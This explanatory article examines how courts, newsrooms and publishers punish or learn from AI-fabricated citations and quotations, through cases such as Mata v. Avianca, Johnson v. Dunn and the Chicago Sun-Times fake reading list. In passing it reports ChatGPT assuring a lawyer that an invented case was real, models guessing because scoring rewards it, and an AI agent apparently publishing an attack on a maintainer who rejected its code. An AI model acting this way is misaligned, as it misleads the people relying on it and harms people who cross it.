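# Blame and learning in the reporting of AI-assisted errors

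## What are blame culture and learning culture, and how do AI fabrications test them?

An *AI fabrication*, often called a hallucination, is a case, quotation, reference or fact that a generative AI system invented and a person then passed on as real. Lawyers have filed fabrications in court, journalists have printed them and academics have cited them. Courts, editors and universities have often responded by naming and punishing the person responsible. Researchers who study accidents in aviation and medicine have long argued that when an organisation punishes people for honest mistakes, it learns little and people hide their errors. That argument may not apply to a lawyer who files an invented case.

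The best-known example is *Mata v. Avianca*. Roberto Mata sued the airline Avianca in New York, alleging that a metal serving cart had struck his knee on a flight from El Salvador. Avianca answered that he had sued too late under the Montreal Convention, a treaty on airlines' liability. Mata's lawyer Steven Schwartz asked ChatGPT for cases holding that a bankruptcy suspends the time limit for suing. On 1 March 2023 his colleague Peter LoDuca signed and filed a brief that relied on decisions no court had issued. The judge, P. Kevin Castel, reconstructed what happened next in *Opinion and Order on Sanctions* (2023).

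Two weeks after the filing, Avianca's lawyers told the court that they could not find most of the cases. Neither Schwartz nor LoDuca withdrew the brief. In April Castel ordered LoDuca to produce the decisions. LoDuca asked for more time, falsely saying that he was on vacation, when it was Schwartz who was going away. He then swore an affidavit that Schwartz had written, with ChatGPT's excerpts attached. Schwartz did not admit where the cases came from until 25 May, after Castel had raised the prospect of sanctions. The lawyers eventually conceded that six opinions were fake. Castel found that both men had acted in bad faith, imposed a joint $5,000 penalty on them and their firm, and ordered them to write to their client and to every judge whose name appeared on a fake opinion.

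Much of that finding rests on the lawyers having defended the cases for months. Castel wrote that if they had admitted what they did in March or April, "the record now would look quite different". The original filing also counted, at least against LoDuca, who had signed it without reading any of the cases it cited.

The publicity was a larger part of the punishment than the financial penalty. The legal news site Above the Law thought the outcome could have been much worse, and noted that the affair had put an ordinary injury suit on the front page of the *New York Times*. Castel considered the publicity when deciding what would deter the lawyers from doing it again. Three years later, the University of North Carolina Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026) reported that other courts had cited *Mata* between 265 and 289 times, depending on the database.

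### Why the inventions look real, and why people pass them on

A language model generates text by predicting what is likely to come next. Legal citations follow a rigid pattern of party names, volume, page, court and year, so a model trained on many of them can produce a correctly formatted citation to a case that doesn't exist. The most prominent fake opinion in *Mata*, titled *Varghese v. China Southern Airlines*, had the names of three real appeal judges and a docket number from a different case, and it cited both real and non-existent precedents. But it began with a claim over one man's death and turned into another man's complaint about losing his seat on an overbooked flight, and Castel called its legal analysis "gibberish".

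A model may invent an answer instead of saying it found nothing because training and evaluation reward guessing. Demir (2026) draws on this argument, made by the computer scientist Adam Tauman Kalai and colleagues, in *Commit or Abstain?*. Suppose a test gives one point for a right answer and zero both for a wrong answer and for "I don't know". A guess with probability *p* of being right has an expected score of *p*, which is better than zero however small *p* is. If a wrong answer lost *c* points, guessing would improve the expected score only when *p* exceeded *c*/(1 + *c*). With a penalty of nine points, the model would need to be more than 90% sure. A lawyer's work resembles the second test, since a wrong answer does more harm than no answer, but on this argument most models have been trained for the first.

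Demir measured the tendency directly with 5,314 test items. Each showed a passage from a court opinion and asked which of several listed holdings (the legal rulings for which courts cite a case) belonged to the case the passage cited. In 1,670 items, Demir swapped the correct holding for a similar one from another case, so the right answer was "none of these". Six generative models still picked a holding in 38% to 86% of those items. These were mostly cheap models running at low reasoning settings in October 2026, so the figures probably overstate how often the strongest systems would make this error.

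The best series on invented citations is in *Who Checks the Citations?* by Liu, Stammbach and Henderson (2026). They gave the same 92 legal drafting prompts to eight successive default versions of free ChatGPT and checked more than 8,000 citations against legal databases. Early GPT-3.5 models invented around 25% of their citations. The rate fell to 1.23% with GPT-4o in mid-2024, then rose to 6.57% with GPT-5.1 in late 2025. The series ends there, and OpenAI has since moved on to GPT-6. These rates are a lower bound on citation errors because they exclude real cases cited for things they never held.

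Even a 1.23% fabrication rate matters when a brief contains many citations. If fabrications occurred independently, a brief with 20 citations would contain at least one about 22% of the time at that rate, and about 74% of the time at 6.57%. These estimates are only a rough guide because fabrications surely cluster. Liu and colleagues also found that newer models include more citations per document and cite more obscure cases, which take longer to check.

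Specialist legal tools also hallucinate, even though they search a database before they answer. Demir and the UNC librarian both cite a 2025 evaluation in which such tools gave hallucinated answers to 17% to 33% of queries. Those figures include misdescribed law as well as invented cases, so they aren't comparable with Liu's percentages. Demir reports that in October 2026 a federal court was dealing with filings whose author admitted taking propositions from Westlaw's AI tool without confirming them.

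None of this explains why a trained professional lets the result through. The fullest evidence is Schwartz's own testimony, though he gave it while facing sanctions, to a judge who disbelieved parts of it. Schwartz trusted ChatGPT, which he had taken for "a super search engine". He looked for *Varghese* and couldn't find it, but told the court he had assumed the case was unpublished, under appeal or hard to access. "I just never thought it could be made up," he said. LoDuca, who had worked with him for more than 25 years, trusted his research and read the brief for style.

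The other explanation lawyers offer is lack of time, which Liu and colleagues document in several court filings. Rodriguez (2026), in *Harboring No Hallucinations*, adds that lawyers have a financial incentive to skip checking, and cites a 2025 survey in which 54% of lawyers at private US firms used generative AI for work. A tool that is nearly always right may well make lawyers more likely to skip checks, since most checks turn up no errors and start to feel like wasted effort.

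### Blame, learning and just culture

Reason's (2000) *Human error* gave the safety field much of its vocabulary for discussing cases like this. The person approach is to blame individuals for "forgetfulness, inattention, or moral weakness", while the system approach is to look at the conditions under which people work and try to build defences that prevent errors or soften their effects. On the person approach, *Mata* is simply a case of two careless lawyers who then misled a judge. The system approach gives investigators more to examine: a research subscription with limited access to federal cases, a signature certifying work the signer had not examined, and a chatbot that told Schwartz *Varghese* was real when he asked.

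Dobbe (2022), in *System Safety and Artificial Intelligence*, applies the same thinking to AI, drawing on the safety engineer Nancy Leveson, who taught that an operator's error is a product of the operator's environment. Dobbe also warns about hindsight bias: investigators who know the outcome see what the operator did wrong and lose sight of what seemed sensible at the time. After a fatal Tesla crash in Florida in 2016, for instance, US investigators acknowledged the drivers' errors but also found that the car's design had permitted overreliance on its automation. Schwartz, as a lawyer, was in a better position than a driver. He had weeks and knew of free websites for looking up any reported decision, so his environment explains his mistake but does not fully excuse it.

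In a *blame culture*, people respond to an error by looking first for the person at fault and punishing them, whereas in a *learning culture* they look first for causes and share them so that others can avoid the error. The contrast owes much to a committee on Britain's National Health Service that included Reason. Its report, *An organisation with a memory* (Donaldson et al., 2000), listed scapegoating among the barriers to learning and described a health service where staff commonly feared reprisals and treated each accident as a one-off.

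Donaldson and colleagues call it passive learning when people draw the right lesson but fail to put it into practice. In one case they describe, a surgical team washed out a patient's urinary tract with plain water instead of a special fluid, and the patient died. Every relevant hospital received details of the accident, but within months a hospital 30 miles away almost repeated it. The surgeon pointed out that the bags of different fluids looked identical from a distance. Telling lawyers about *Mata* looks a lot like circulating the details of that accident. The equivalent of redesigning the bags would be software that stops a brief when it cannot match a citation to a real case. Such software is still crude; the best checker Liu and colleagues tested caught 84.4% of the errors they had planted, but its overall score implies that more than half of its warnings were false alarms.

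Neither camp's position deals adequately with deceit, so the safety field settled on a third term, *just culture*, which protects honest error and its reporting but still punishes recklessness and deceit. Geraghty, in *Just Culture*, traces the idea to a 1997 book by Reason and credits David Marx with carrying it into health care. Marx, an engineer and lawyer who had worked on aviation safety, wrote the paper that became the focal point for reconciling "no blame" with accountability, according to PSNet's *In Conversation with...David Marx, JD* (2007). Marx (2001), in *Patient Safety and the “Just Culture”*, holds that disciplining honest mistakes does little for safety, but also that a system cannot let people report any conduct with impunity.

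By that standard, *Mata* is a poor example of blame culture, because a just culture would also have punished the false affidavit. It is harder to judge a lawyer who trusts the tool, files a fake citation and admits it as soon as someone asks. In 2023, that lawyer could plausibly say it had never occurred to them that the tool might invent a citation. After three years of headlines, failing to check looks much more like recklessness, even though the tool, the deadline and the temptation may not have changed.

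### Three things "disclosure" can mean

Arguments about whether punishment makes people hide things tend to confuse three acts that happen at different times. *Use disclosure* is saying that AI was used in a piece of work, whether or not the work contains an error. Some judges require it by standing order. *Candour after exposure* is answering fully and truthfully once someone else has found the error. A *self-report* is telling others about the error before anyone else has noticed it.

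Schwartz and LoDuca failed at all three. They did not mention ChatGPT in the April affidavit, gave misleading answers for weeks after Avianca's challenge, and never wrote to withdraw the brief. The only self-correction came from the lawyers they hired to defend them, who accidentally listed three of the fake cases in their own brief's table of authorities, then noticed the error and fixed it unprompted. Castel mentioned this only in a footnote, calling it an innocent mistake. The error was easy to admit because everyone in the courtroom already knew the cases were fake.

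Public records mostly show how candid people are after their errors are exposed. A court usually writes about a fabrication because an opponent or a judge found it, and the opinion then describes how the lawyer responded. A lawyer who catches a fake citation the night before filing doesn't appear in these records, and neither does one who files a fake citation that nobody checks. The UNC librarian, after reading many of these decisions, found it "somewhat chillingly" clear that they cover only the people who got caught. Even hundreds of court opinions therefore provide very little evidence of how many other lawyers quietly corrected an error or hid one.

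### Two claims about punishment

The first claim is that public punishment makes people check their work. American courts impose sanctions on that theory. Rule 11 of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure, which Castel applied, limits a sanction to what will deter the lawyer and others in a similar position. To meet that limit, Castel chose $5,000 as "sufficient but not more than necessary."

The second claim is that punishment makes people conceal their errors. Marx counts public condemnation as part of the punishment, perhaps the worse part. He cites the physician Lucian Leape's testimony to the US Congress that hospital reporting systems pick up only 2% to 3% of major errors, and adds that health workers often "report only what they cannot conceal". The figure is consistent with the claim but doesn't prove it, since busy staff may also miss an error or lack time to report it.

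Fear can change what people report as well as how often they report. Marx imagines a hospital worker who labels blood samples away from the bedside, against the rules, so that she can turn off a bright light for an annoyed patient. She mislabels a tube, and the patient has a bad reaction. Marx asks whether, if she expected discipline for breaking the rule, she would have claimed that she followed procedure and had no idea how the mix-up happened. Such a report would leave the hospital with the wrong cause.

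Both claims can be true, because they concern different stages. Suppose, for illustration, that 100 of 1,000 filings contain a fabrication and the lawyers report 20 of these themselves, leaving 80 for others to find or miss. If harsh publicity halves the errors to 50 and cuts self-reports to two, only 48 errors go unreported, and the courts are better off even though self-reporting has collapsed. If the same publicity reduces errors only to 90, with three self-reports, the number unreported rises to 87. We cannot distinguish the two cases by counting self-reports, because these fall steeply in both.

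The two claims also lead to opposite conclusions about reform. When an opponent seeks sanctions under Rule 11, a lawyer can currently avoid them by withdrawing or correcting the filing within 21 days. Rodriguez, who thinks current sanctions have failed to deter, wants to abolish this safe harbour for AI fabrications. The proposal makes sense if deterrence matters most, because the grace period lets a lawyer skip the checking and still avoid sanctions when caught. But if concealment is the bigger danger, abolishing the safe harbour would remove one of the few rewards the rule offers for correcting an error.

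## How do courts punish lawyers who file AI fabrications?

American judges punish AI fabrications with existing powers, mostly Rule 11. Under that rule, a lawyer who signs a filing certifies that, after a reasonable inquiry, its legal arguments have a basis in existing law. Where Rule 11 doesn't apply, judges use the court's *inherent authority*, its long-standing power to discipline the lawyers who appear before it. Carelessness can be enough for a Rule 11 sanction, but a judge who relies on inherent authority has to find bad faith or something equivalent.

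### A Rule 11 case from start to finish

In *Lifetime Well LLC v. IBSPOT.COM Inc*, federal judge Mark Kearney (2026) sanctioned two lawyers over a motion to dismiss a trademark suit in Philadelphia. Yen-Yi Anderson, a New York lawyer, had prepared the motion with a new law clerk. Jeffrey Goldin, her local co-counsel, signed and filed it without reading the cases it cited. Kearney's staff found eight citations to authorities that did not support the point, came from an irrelevant jurisdiction or did not contain the words quoted. Kearney then waited two weeks to see whether the other side would file false citations too. It didn't, and its lawyers had spotted one of the false quotations themselves.

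Kearney next issued an *order to show cause*, which describes what lawyers appear to have done wrong and requires them to explain why the court should not punish them. A judge must issue one before imposing a fine without a request from the other side. Rule 11's safe harbour did not protect Anderson and Goldin because no opponent had asked for sanctions.

Both answered in writing. Anderson swore that she had asked the clerk to check every citation, that the clerk had used LexisNexis's AI research tools without the firm's knowledge, and that the deadline was very short. She had also fired the clerk. Goldin apologised, took a course on AI, and arranged to receive future drafts 48 hours before they were due, with copies of every authority. Some judges hold a hearing at this stage to question the lawyers in person.

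Kearney found that both had violated Rule 11. In the federal circuit that covers Pennsylvania, negligence is enough to violate the rule, and a lawyer who signs a filing cannot delegate the duty to check it. Anderson had also ignored a warning. On the day the other side flagged the false quotation, her staff caught the clerk using AI in two other cases. She did not recheck the motion, and a week later she filed a reply that did not correct any errors.

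Kearney fined Anderson $4,000, which she had to pay out of her own pocket to a New York legal project for entrepreneurs. Goldin paid nothing. Both had to send the ruling and their new AI policies to lawyers' organisations and ask them to share the documents with members. Kearney wanted other lawyers to learn from the case, and he criticised Anderson for firing the clerk instead of training her. But the policy Anderson had to circulate was one of zero tolerance and immediate dismissal. A junior lawyer who reads it may well conclude that it is safest to keep quiet about using AI.

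### What the inquiry in Johnson v. Dunn found

*Johnson v. Dunn* (2025), a ruling by the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of Alabama, gives an unusually full account of how fabrications got through a large firm. The firm, Butler Snow, was defending the former head of Alabama's prisons against a suit by a prisoner, Frankie Johnson. On 15 May 2025, Johnson's lawyers told the court that five citations in two routine motions from the firm appeared to be made up. Judge Anna Manasco searched for the citations and found none of them. The next day, a Friday, she ordered the firm and its lawyers to explain themselves by Monday afternoon. They admitted that a partner had used ChatGPT. She questioned them at a hearing that Wednesday, let them submit more evidence, and ruled in July.

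The partner, Matthew Reeves, had added the citations to drafts by William Cranford, who reported to him. Cranford checked Reeves's edits for facts and grammar, but he did not normally check citations that his supervisors had added. Cranford signed and filed both motions. William Lunsford, who led the group, did not read the first motion. Reeves sent back his edits to the second at about 2:45 on a Sunday morning. Lunsford scanned the motion that night and replied within about fifteen minutes, reasoning that Reeves had already reviewed it.

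Lunsford told Manasco that the group expected whoever added a citation to have checked it. This was somewhat reasonable because Lunsford and Reeves usually took citations from the group's earlier briefs. It stopped being safe once Reeves took citations from a chatbot, which his colleagues could not easily detect. The lawyers giving these accounts faced sanctions, and each had an interest in showing that checking was someone else's job, but their accounts are consistent and nobody disputed them.

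Butler Snow had warned all its lawyers in June 2023 that AI output could look well researched and be wholly inaccurate. Under its policy, anyone who wanted to use AI for research needed written permission from a practice group leader and then had to check the results by traditional means. Reeves knew the rule and broke it. Lunsford, the leader he should have asked, had never received a request from anyone.

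In *When AI Policies Fail*, the retired Florida judge Ralph Artigliere (2025) concludes that even the best policies are useless without personal accountability. I think a gap in the policy matters at least as much.

The firm's lawyers knew when they could use AI, but nobody was assigned to check finished motions. After the scandal, the firm promised that someone would confirm before any filing that each cited authority exists and is accurate and relevant. It also promised to make clear that junior lawyers who sign a filing must verify even a partner's additions.

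The hearing also led to an audit. Butler Snow reviewed the lawyers' Alabama federal filings since April 2023, then paid another firm, Morgan Lewis, to repeat the work. Twenty-eight Morgan Lewis lawyers checked more than 2,400 citations in 330 filings and found no other fabrications, so the five fakes came to roughly two per thousand citations. The total number of citations is rarely known in such cases. Still, little can be inferred from this rate about lawyers who use chatbots routinely, because Reeves swore that he had used ChatGPT for citations only in these two motions.

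Manasco could not use Rule 11, because it excludes motions about discovery, the exchange of evidence before trial. Alabama's rule against false statements to a court covers only knowing ones. She therefore relied on her inherent authority and found that the conduct of all three men was "tantamount to bad faith", including the two who hadn't known ChatGPT was used. She reprimanded them publicly, removed them from the case and referred them to the state bar. She also sent the order for publication in the official reports and made them give it to every lawyer in their firm, and to the client, opposing counsel and judge in each of their pending cases. She decided not to suspend them because of the clean audit. She did not penalize the firm, because it had taken reasonable precautions.

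### Similar facts, different penalties

Two months before Manasco's ruling, Michael Wilner, a retired magistrate judge, dealt with a similar failure in *Lacey v. State Farm*, a California insurance case. He was serving as special master, someone a court appoints to handle part of a case. Artigliere and Hamilton (2025), in *Reasonable or Overreach?*, recount that he couldn't find two authorities cited in a brief and emailed the lawyers about them. The lawyers sent back a version that removed those two but still contained other AI errors. Vaquill AI's *AI Hallucination Sanctions Tracker* (2026), a legal AI vendor's list compiled from court orders, reports that about nine of the 27 citations in the original brief were wrong. One lawyer had used AI tools to write an outline, and lawyers at a second firm had used it in the brief without checking it.

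Like Manasco, Wilner found conduct tantamount to bad faith. But he ordered the two firms to pay $31,100, most of it for his own fees, and declined to punish or name any individual. He accepted their apologies and wrote that "justice would not be served by piling on them". He also rejected the briefs and denied the motion they supported, though the client was not at fault.

*In re Martin*, a Chicago bankruptcy case, was decided five days before Manasco's order. A lawyer had filed a brief with invented quotations and authorities, then accepted responsibility and withdrew the brief. The judge imposed a $5,500 fine and sent the lawyer and a senior partner to a national training programme on AI for bankruptcy practitioners.

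The lawyers in all three cases admitted the error and apologised once the court pressed them. Those in *Lacey* arguably had the weaker excuse, because Wilner had told them about two of the bad citations and they still failed to check the rest. Yet Manasco punished the individuals and spared the firm, while Wilner did the reverse. Wilner's approach makes more sense if the error came from how a team divided its work, since a firm can change that. Manasco's makes more sense for Reeves, who broke a rule he knew about, than for Cranford, who followed his group's ordinary practice.

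### From training to suspension

Rodriguez found that individual fines in Rule 11 cases had ranged from $250 to $7,500. In January 2026, Kearney described $1,000 to $10,000 as routine. Fines at the lower end remain common. In November 2026, a Delaware magistrate judge imposed $3,000 sanctions on two lawyers, according to Law360's *2 Attys Fined For AI Citation Errors But Local Counsel Spared*.

Some judges impose no fine. NWSidebar's *Parade of Horribles* (2026) describes an Oregon firm that promptly admitted two fake citations and satisfied the court with its own remedial steps. Bloomberg Law's *Lawyer Who Misused AI Issued Non-Monetary Sanctions by Judge* (2026) reports that a judge in Maine ordered a lawyer to take a course on generative AI and write clear procedures for her firm. The examples below, from Vaquill AI's list of 19 cases, show heavier penalties.

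| Penalty | Example |
|---|---|
| Public admonishment | *In re Nwaubani*, March 2026: three non-existent cases, no fine |
| Fine and training | *Gauthier v. Goodyear*, November 2024: $2,000 and a course on generative AI |
| Loss of pay | *United States v. Farris*, April 2026: no payment to a court-appointed lawyer for the appeal |
| Removal from the case | *Wadsworth v. Walmart*, February 2025: removal and $3,000 for the drafter, $1,000 each for two lawyers who signed without reviewing |
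| Ban from one court | *Withers v. City of Aberdeen*, June 2026: two years for two lawyers, with fines of $2,500 and $3,500 |
| Suspension of a licence | *People v. Crabill*, November 2023: a year and a day, with 90 days to serve and the rest on probation |

The largest bill on that list comes from *Couvrette v. Wisnovsky*, an Oregon family's dispute over a winery. The plaintiffs' lawyers cited 15 non-existent cases and eight fabricated quotations across three briefs. Judge Mark Clarke fined the lead lawyer $500 for each fake case and $1,000 for each fake quotation, a total of $15,500. The other side's costs and fees added $94,704, of which the local lawyer had to pay 15%, according to Mealey's *Fake Citations Lead To $15,500 Sanction, $94,700 In Costs And Fees* (2026). The fine made up about a seventh of the combined total of about $110,000.

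ABA Journal's *Federal judge hands down $110K penalty against 2 lawyers for AI errors* reports that Clarke called the case "a notorious outlier in both degree and volume". When the defendants exposed the fakes, the lead lawyer deleted them and refiled the argument, which Clarke considered a cover-up. Clarke also permanently dismissed the plaintiffs' claims, ending their $12 million suit. He had evidence that one of the plaintiffs had used the AI tool herself, so the dismissal did not punish a wholly innocent client.

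The sanctions in *Whiting v. City of Athens*, which the Sixth Circuit appeals court decided in March 2026, may have been larger than those in *Couvrette*. Dinsmore's *6th Circuit Court of Appeals Issues Six-Figure Sanctions for Three AI-Hallucinated Appeals* puts the total at $116,315, counting a $45,000 fine for each of two lawyers and $26,315 in fees. Vaquill AI, which says it checked the order, lists fines of $15,000 each. That would make the total about $56,000, well below the amount in *Couvrette*.

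Judges punish repeat offenses more severely. In 2025, a Philadelphia judge imposed a $2,500 sanction in *Bunce v. Visual Technology Innovations, Inc*. A later ruling in the same case imposed $5,000 and more training for improper AI use (Scott, 2026). A New York judge went much further, entering judgment against the client of a lawyer who had filed false citations on three occasions, as Law360's *Judge Says AI Errors Show Atty Can't 'Learn' From Mistakes* (2026) reported.

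Suspension can harm a lawyer more than any of these fines, since a suspended lawyer cannot earn a living in that court. Tort Talk (2026) reports that a federal judge in Pennsylvania fined a lawyer only $1,500 in June but barred him from the district for six months. One court's suspension can also lead others to suspend the same lawyer. Mullane (2026) reports that in *Matter of Mike Singh Sethi*, the immigration appeals board suspended a lawyer for six months because the Ninth Circuit had already done so.

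The longest suspensions usually involve more than a fake citation. On 24 November 2026 Ohio's Supreme Court suspended a lawyer indefinitely for dishonesty about four AI-invented cases, but Court News Ohio's *Attorney Suspended for Fake AI Cases, Other Ethics Violations* (2026) also lists neglect of clients and more than $647,000 in judgments that she owes. Florida suspended another lawyer for two years. Artigliere (2026), in *AI Hallucinations, Sanctions, and Context*, checked the disciplinary findings and found that the lawyer had defied court orders, filed for bankruptcy in bad faith and missed his own disciplinary hearing, details that headlines about AI might easily omit. The two-year ban in *Withers* is harder to explain by other misconduct, because Vaquill AI's summary mentions unchecked AI work but no deceit.

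### England's approach

English judges leave more of the punishment to the professions' regulators. In the leading ruling, *Ayinde* (June 2025), two senior judges dealt with two cases together. In one, a barrister had cited five non-existent cases in a housing claim against the London borough of Haringey. In the other, a solicitor had relied on his client's research in a claim against a Qatari bank, and 18 of the 45 authorities cited did not exist.

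The judges listed a court's options, from public criticism and costs orders to referral to a regulator, contempt proceedings and, in the worst cases, referral to the police. They thought the barrister's conduct was serious enough for contempt but chose not to pursue it, partly because she was very junior and there were questions about her training and supervision. They referred her and the solicitors involved to their regulators. They also told the heads of barristers' chambers and the managing partners of law firms to take practical measures against such errors, and warned that courts would ask about those measures in future cases. This instruction is closer to the system approach than most American orders are, because it holds the people who run a workplace responsible for how it checks citations.

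Dino (2026) reported in September, in *UK tribunal bans foreign lawyer over AI-generated false case citations*, that a UK tribunal had banned a lawyer who repeatedly failed to verify AI-assisted submissions.

### When a judge or government lawyer makes the error

Working for the government does not exempt a lawyer from sanctions. In *Fivehouse v. U.S. Department of Defense* (2026), a federal court in North Carolina found that a government lawyer's brief attributed claims to opinions that did not contain them. He had attributed one to pages 295 and 296 of an opinion that ends on page 295. According to Vaquill AI, the court found that he had used AI, failed to check the brief and not been candid about it. The judge reprimanded him publicly but did not fine him, because he had already suffered professional consequences. Manasco, by contrast, had refused to treat the lawyers' embarrassment in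 the press as a reason to reduce her sanctions.

Rule 11 does not apply to judges. In July 2025 two federal judges, Julien Neals in New Jersey and Henry Wingate in Mississippi, withdrew rulings after lawyers questioned their accuracy. Senator Chuck Grassley, who chairs the Senate Judiciary Committee, publicly criticized them for publishing the faulty rulings, according to Bloomberg Law's *AI-Faked Cases Become Core Issue Irritating Overworked Judges*. The judges told him that an intern had used ChatGPT in one case and a law clerk had used Perplexity in the other, and that the drafts had been issued before the usual review. Both described new checks in their chambers.

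Like Cranford, each judge had signed work in which someone else had used AI. Artigliere and Hamilton point out that people generally don't treat such errors by judges as recklessness tantamount to bad faith. They don't offer this as an excuse for lawyers, but it weakens the argument that an unchecked signature proves something close to bad faith. The gentler treatment of judges also can't be justified on the ground that their errors do less harm. An opponent can answer a false citation in a brief, but a ruling binds the parties until someone overturns or withdraws it.

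### How severe should the penalty be?

Manasco argued mainly that modest fines and reprimands had failed. If they worked, she wrote, "there would not be so many cases to cite". The rising number of cases isn't enough to prove this, because lawyers' use of AI was rising too. She also thought a fine was too small a response to fabrications, which waste opponents' and judges' time, delay other cases and reduce public confidence in the courts. A reprimand also does little harm to a lawyer whose client doesn't mind it. Alabama's attorney general had told her, through a representative, that Lunsford remained his "counsel of choice".

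Butler Snow asked for leniency because real cases supported every point for which Reeves had cited fake ones. Manasco called that "pure luck" and gave no credit for it. She argued that leniency would tempt lawyers who felt sure of the law to let AI supply the citations. This seems right even under just culture, since Reeves took the same risk whether or not the law supported him.

Artigliere and Hamilton think her penalties went too far. They note that reported fabrications are few beside the millions of filings American courts receive each year, though that comparison leaves out every fabrication nobody caught. They would have judges rate a case as low, medium or high on four questions:

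- How much harm did the error do, to the case and to the courts?
- How culpable was each lawyer, given what they knew, their role and any warnings they had received?
- How quickly and fully did the lawyers correct the error, and did they report it themselves?
- What does deterrence require, given any earlier errors, the narrower remedies available and the effect on other clients?

Low or medium ratings would lead to a corrected filing, payment of the other side's fees, a written admonition or training. Medium or high ratings would justify a public reprimand. Removal from the case, suspension from a particular court and referral to the bar would require high ratings, and broader suspension would require several high ratings plus aggravating facts. The paper suggests that the test might have produced lighter penalties in *Johnson v. Dunn* and distinguished Reeves from the two colleagues who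 didn't know he had used ChatGPT.

The test's best feature is that it treats each lawyer separately. But it has no rule for combining the four ratings, so two judges could agree on every fact and still reach different penalties. The rating for harm is especially open to dispute. Artigliere and Hamilton's list of harms includes wasted court time and damaged public confidence, which were central to Manasco's argument for a severe penalty. But when they apply the test to her case, they focus on how little the opposing party suffered.

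In 2026, Artigliere restated the test with a different set of factors: the lawyer's state of mind, failures of verification, the response once the error was discovered, and actual or potential harm. Counting potential harm makes the sanction depend less on luck. But the test no longer includes deterrence, which is the standard Rule 11 sets for any sanction.

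## How do newsrooms and scholarly publishers respond to AI fabrications?

Editors and publishers can withdraw the work, dismiss or suspend their own staff, and refuse to publish someone again, but they cannot fine anyone or make them testify. They also choose how much to tell the public. A newspaper can take an article down within hours without explaining anything. In *Johnson v. Dunn*, by contrast, Manasco set out her findings in full, so anyone who reads her order can follow the fake citations from Reeves's chatbot to the signed motion.

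### Corrections, retractions and editor's notes

A *correction* fixes a particular error and leaves the rest of the work in place. In a *retraction*, the publisher withdraws the whole work as unreliable. Journals normally keep a retracted paper online, mark it as retracted and publish a notice with the reason, whereas newsrooms often delete the article. An *editor's note* is any statement editors attach to a piece, for example to announce a retraction, explain a correction or warn readers that the editors are looking into a complaint.

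Editors can issue a correction or a retraction without explaining how the error happened. Corrections probably reveal less about AI fabrications, since a journal can replace an invented reference with a real one and describe the change as a fix to the reference list. A retraction at least shows readers that the problem was serious, but how much they learn about the cause depends mostly on what the editors are willing to write.

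In August 2025, *Wired and Business Insider remove 'AI-written' freelance articles* (Tobitt, 2025) exposed a supposed freelancer called Margaux Blanchard, whose features quoted people who did not appear to exist. The Californian news site SFGate replaced its Blanchard story with a note that, because of questions about the article, "it has been removed pending an internal investigation". Readers could not tell from the note whether the problem was plagiarism, libel or invention.

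Tobitt reports in *Wired says ‘AI-written’ story did not have ‘proper fact-check process’* that Wired's managers published a post about their own mistakes. They wrote "We made errors here" and admitted that the story had missed both a thorough fact-check and a "top edit", a second edit by someone more senior. They added that first-time contributors should generally get both. An editor at another magazine could read the post and ask whether their own new freelancers do.

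Wired had removed the story in May, though, and its managers wrote the fuller account only after Tobitt's article had made the affair public.

### The fake books in the Chicago Sun-Times

On 18 May 2025, the *Chicago Sun-Times* distributed a 64-page supplement on summer activities called "Heat Index". It recommended 15 books, ten of which did not exist. One was *Tidewater*, supposedly by the novelist Isabel Allende.

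A book blogger noticed the list on Monday evening and posted a photo of it on Instagram, according to the timeline in Ragan's *Chicago Sun-Times learns artificial intelligence the hard way*. The newspaper missed the post. Early on Tuesday, one of her followers shared the photo on Bluesky, where it drew hundreds of comments. At 8:44 a.m., an executive emailed Melissa Bell, who runs Chicago Public Media, the nonprofit that owns the paper. Bell thought the photo was itself an AI-generated joke.

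The Chicago Sun-Times first distanced itself from a summer reading list it had printed, which included nonexistent books. Axios' *Chicago paper's "reading list" full of fake, likely AI-generated titles* (2025) quotes the newspaper's statement that the list "is not editorial content" and that the newsroom had neither created nor approved it. This was accurate, but the newspaper did not say who had. A reporter found out the same morning that the writer was a freelancer, Marco Buscaglia. In 404 Media's *Chicago Sun-Times Prints AI-Generated Summer Reading List With Books That Don't Exist*, Buscaglia admitted that he had used AI and missed the errors, and offered "no excuses".

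Nobody at the newspaper had read the supplement before printing it. A Chicago Public Media executive explained in 404 Media's *Viral AI-Generated Summer Guide Printed by Chicago Sun-Times* that the newspaper had bought the section from King Features, a syndicate owned by the magazine group Hearst, and had never reviewed such inserts. Since the supplier was a publisher, he said, "we falsely made the assumption there would be an editorial process". The lawyers at Butler Snow had similarly assumed that whoever added a citation had checked it.

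Bell's full account, about 2,430 words long, appeared nine days after the first statements. She listed five human mistakes, including her own overly quick approval of the King Features deal. Her circulation department had wanted the supplement to save money. Her company had circulated a first draft of an AI policy only that year and had not finished it. Belshaw, in *It's so emblematic of the moment we're in*, quotes the passage where Bell grants that AI played a part but points out that people, not AI, submitted the stories, sent them to partners and printed them.

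This is close to what Reason called the system approach. As a result, Chicago Public Media now requires licensed material to show where it came from, does not present it as the newsroom's work, and has a standards team review it with editors. Capitol Fax's *Sun-Times in AI flap* (2025) reproduces an earlier statement that promised subscribers they would not pay for the edition. Axios' *Sun-Times fallout* (2025) adds that the paper had just cut its editorial staff by 20%. The newsroom had never reviewed such inserts, so the cut cannot directly explain why nobody read the supplement, but the same shortage of money was a reason for buying it.

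The company that bought the list explained its own failure in detail. The account includes much less detail about what happened at King Features, which sold the list and where an editor should have had the first chance to catch the fakes. King Features blamed the writer, Buscaglia. It fired him (Fortune, 2025) and said he had broken its strict policy against AI and had not disclosed his use of it. Its chief executive declined to comment to Ragan.

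### Journalists who mistook a summary for a quotation

Ars Technica, a technology news site, has long covered the risks of relying on AI. On 13 February 2026 it published a story about Scott Shambaugh, a volunteer who maintains a widely used software library. After he rejected code from an AI agent, the agent apparently published an attack on him. The story included several sentences, attributed to Shambaugh's blog, that he had never written, and he pointed this out.

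404 Media's *Ars Technica Pulls Article With AI Fabricated Quotes About AI Generated Article* dates the story's removal to the same day, while TheWrap's *Ars Technica Fires Reporter Over AI-Generated Quotes* dates it to two days later. Ars Technica's editor-in-chief, Ken Fisher, apologised to readers and to Shambaugh in a note on 15 February. Fisher wrote that an AI tool had generated the quotations, that publishing them broke the site's written policy, and that a review of recent work had found no other cases.

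The reporter responsible, Benj Edwards, gave a much more useful explanation on Bluesky, which Dupré quotes at length in *Ars Technica Fires Reporter After AI Controversy Involving Fabricated Quotes*. Edwards was working in bed with a fever and very little sleep when he tried an experimental AI tool meant to extract exact quotations from source material. When it failed, he asked ChatGPT to help him work out why, and ended up with a paraphrase of Shambaugh's words that he mistook for the original. He said his co-author had no part in the error.

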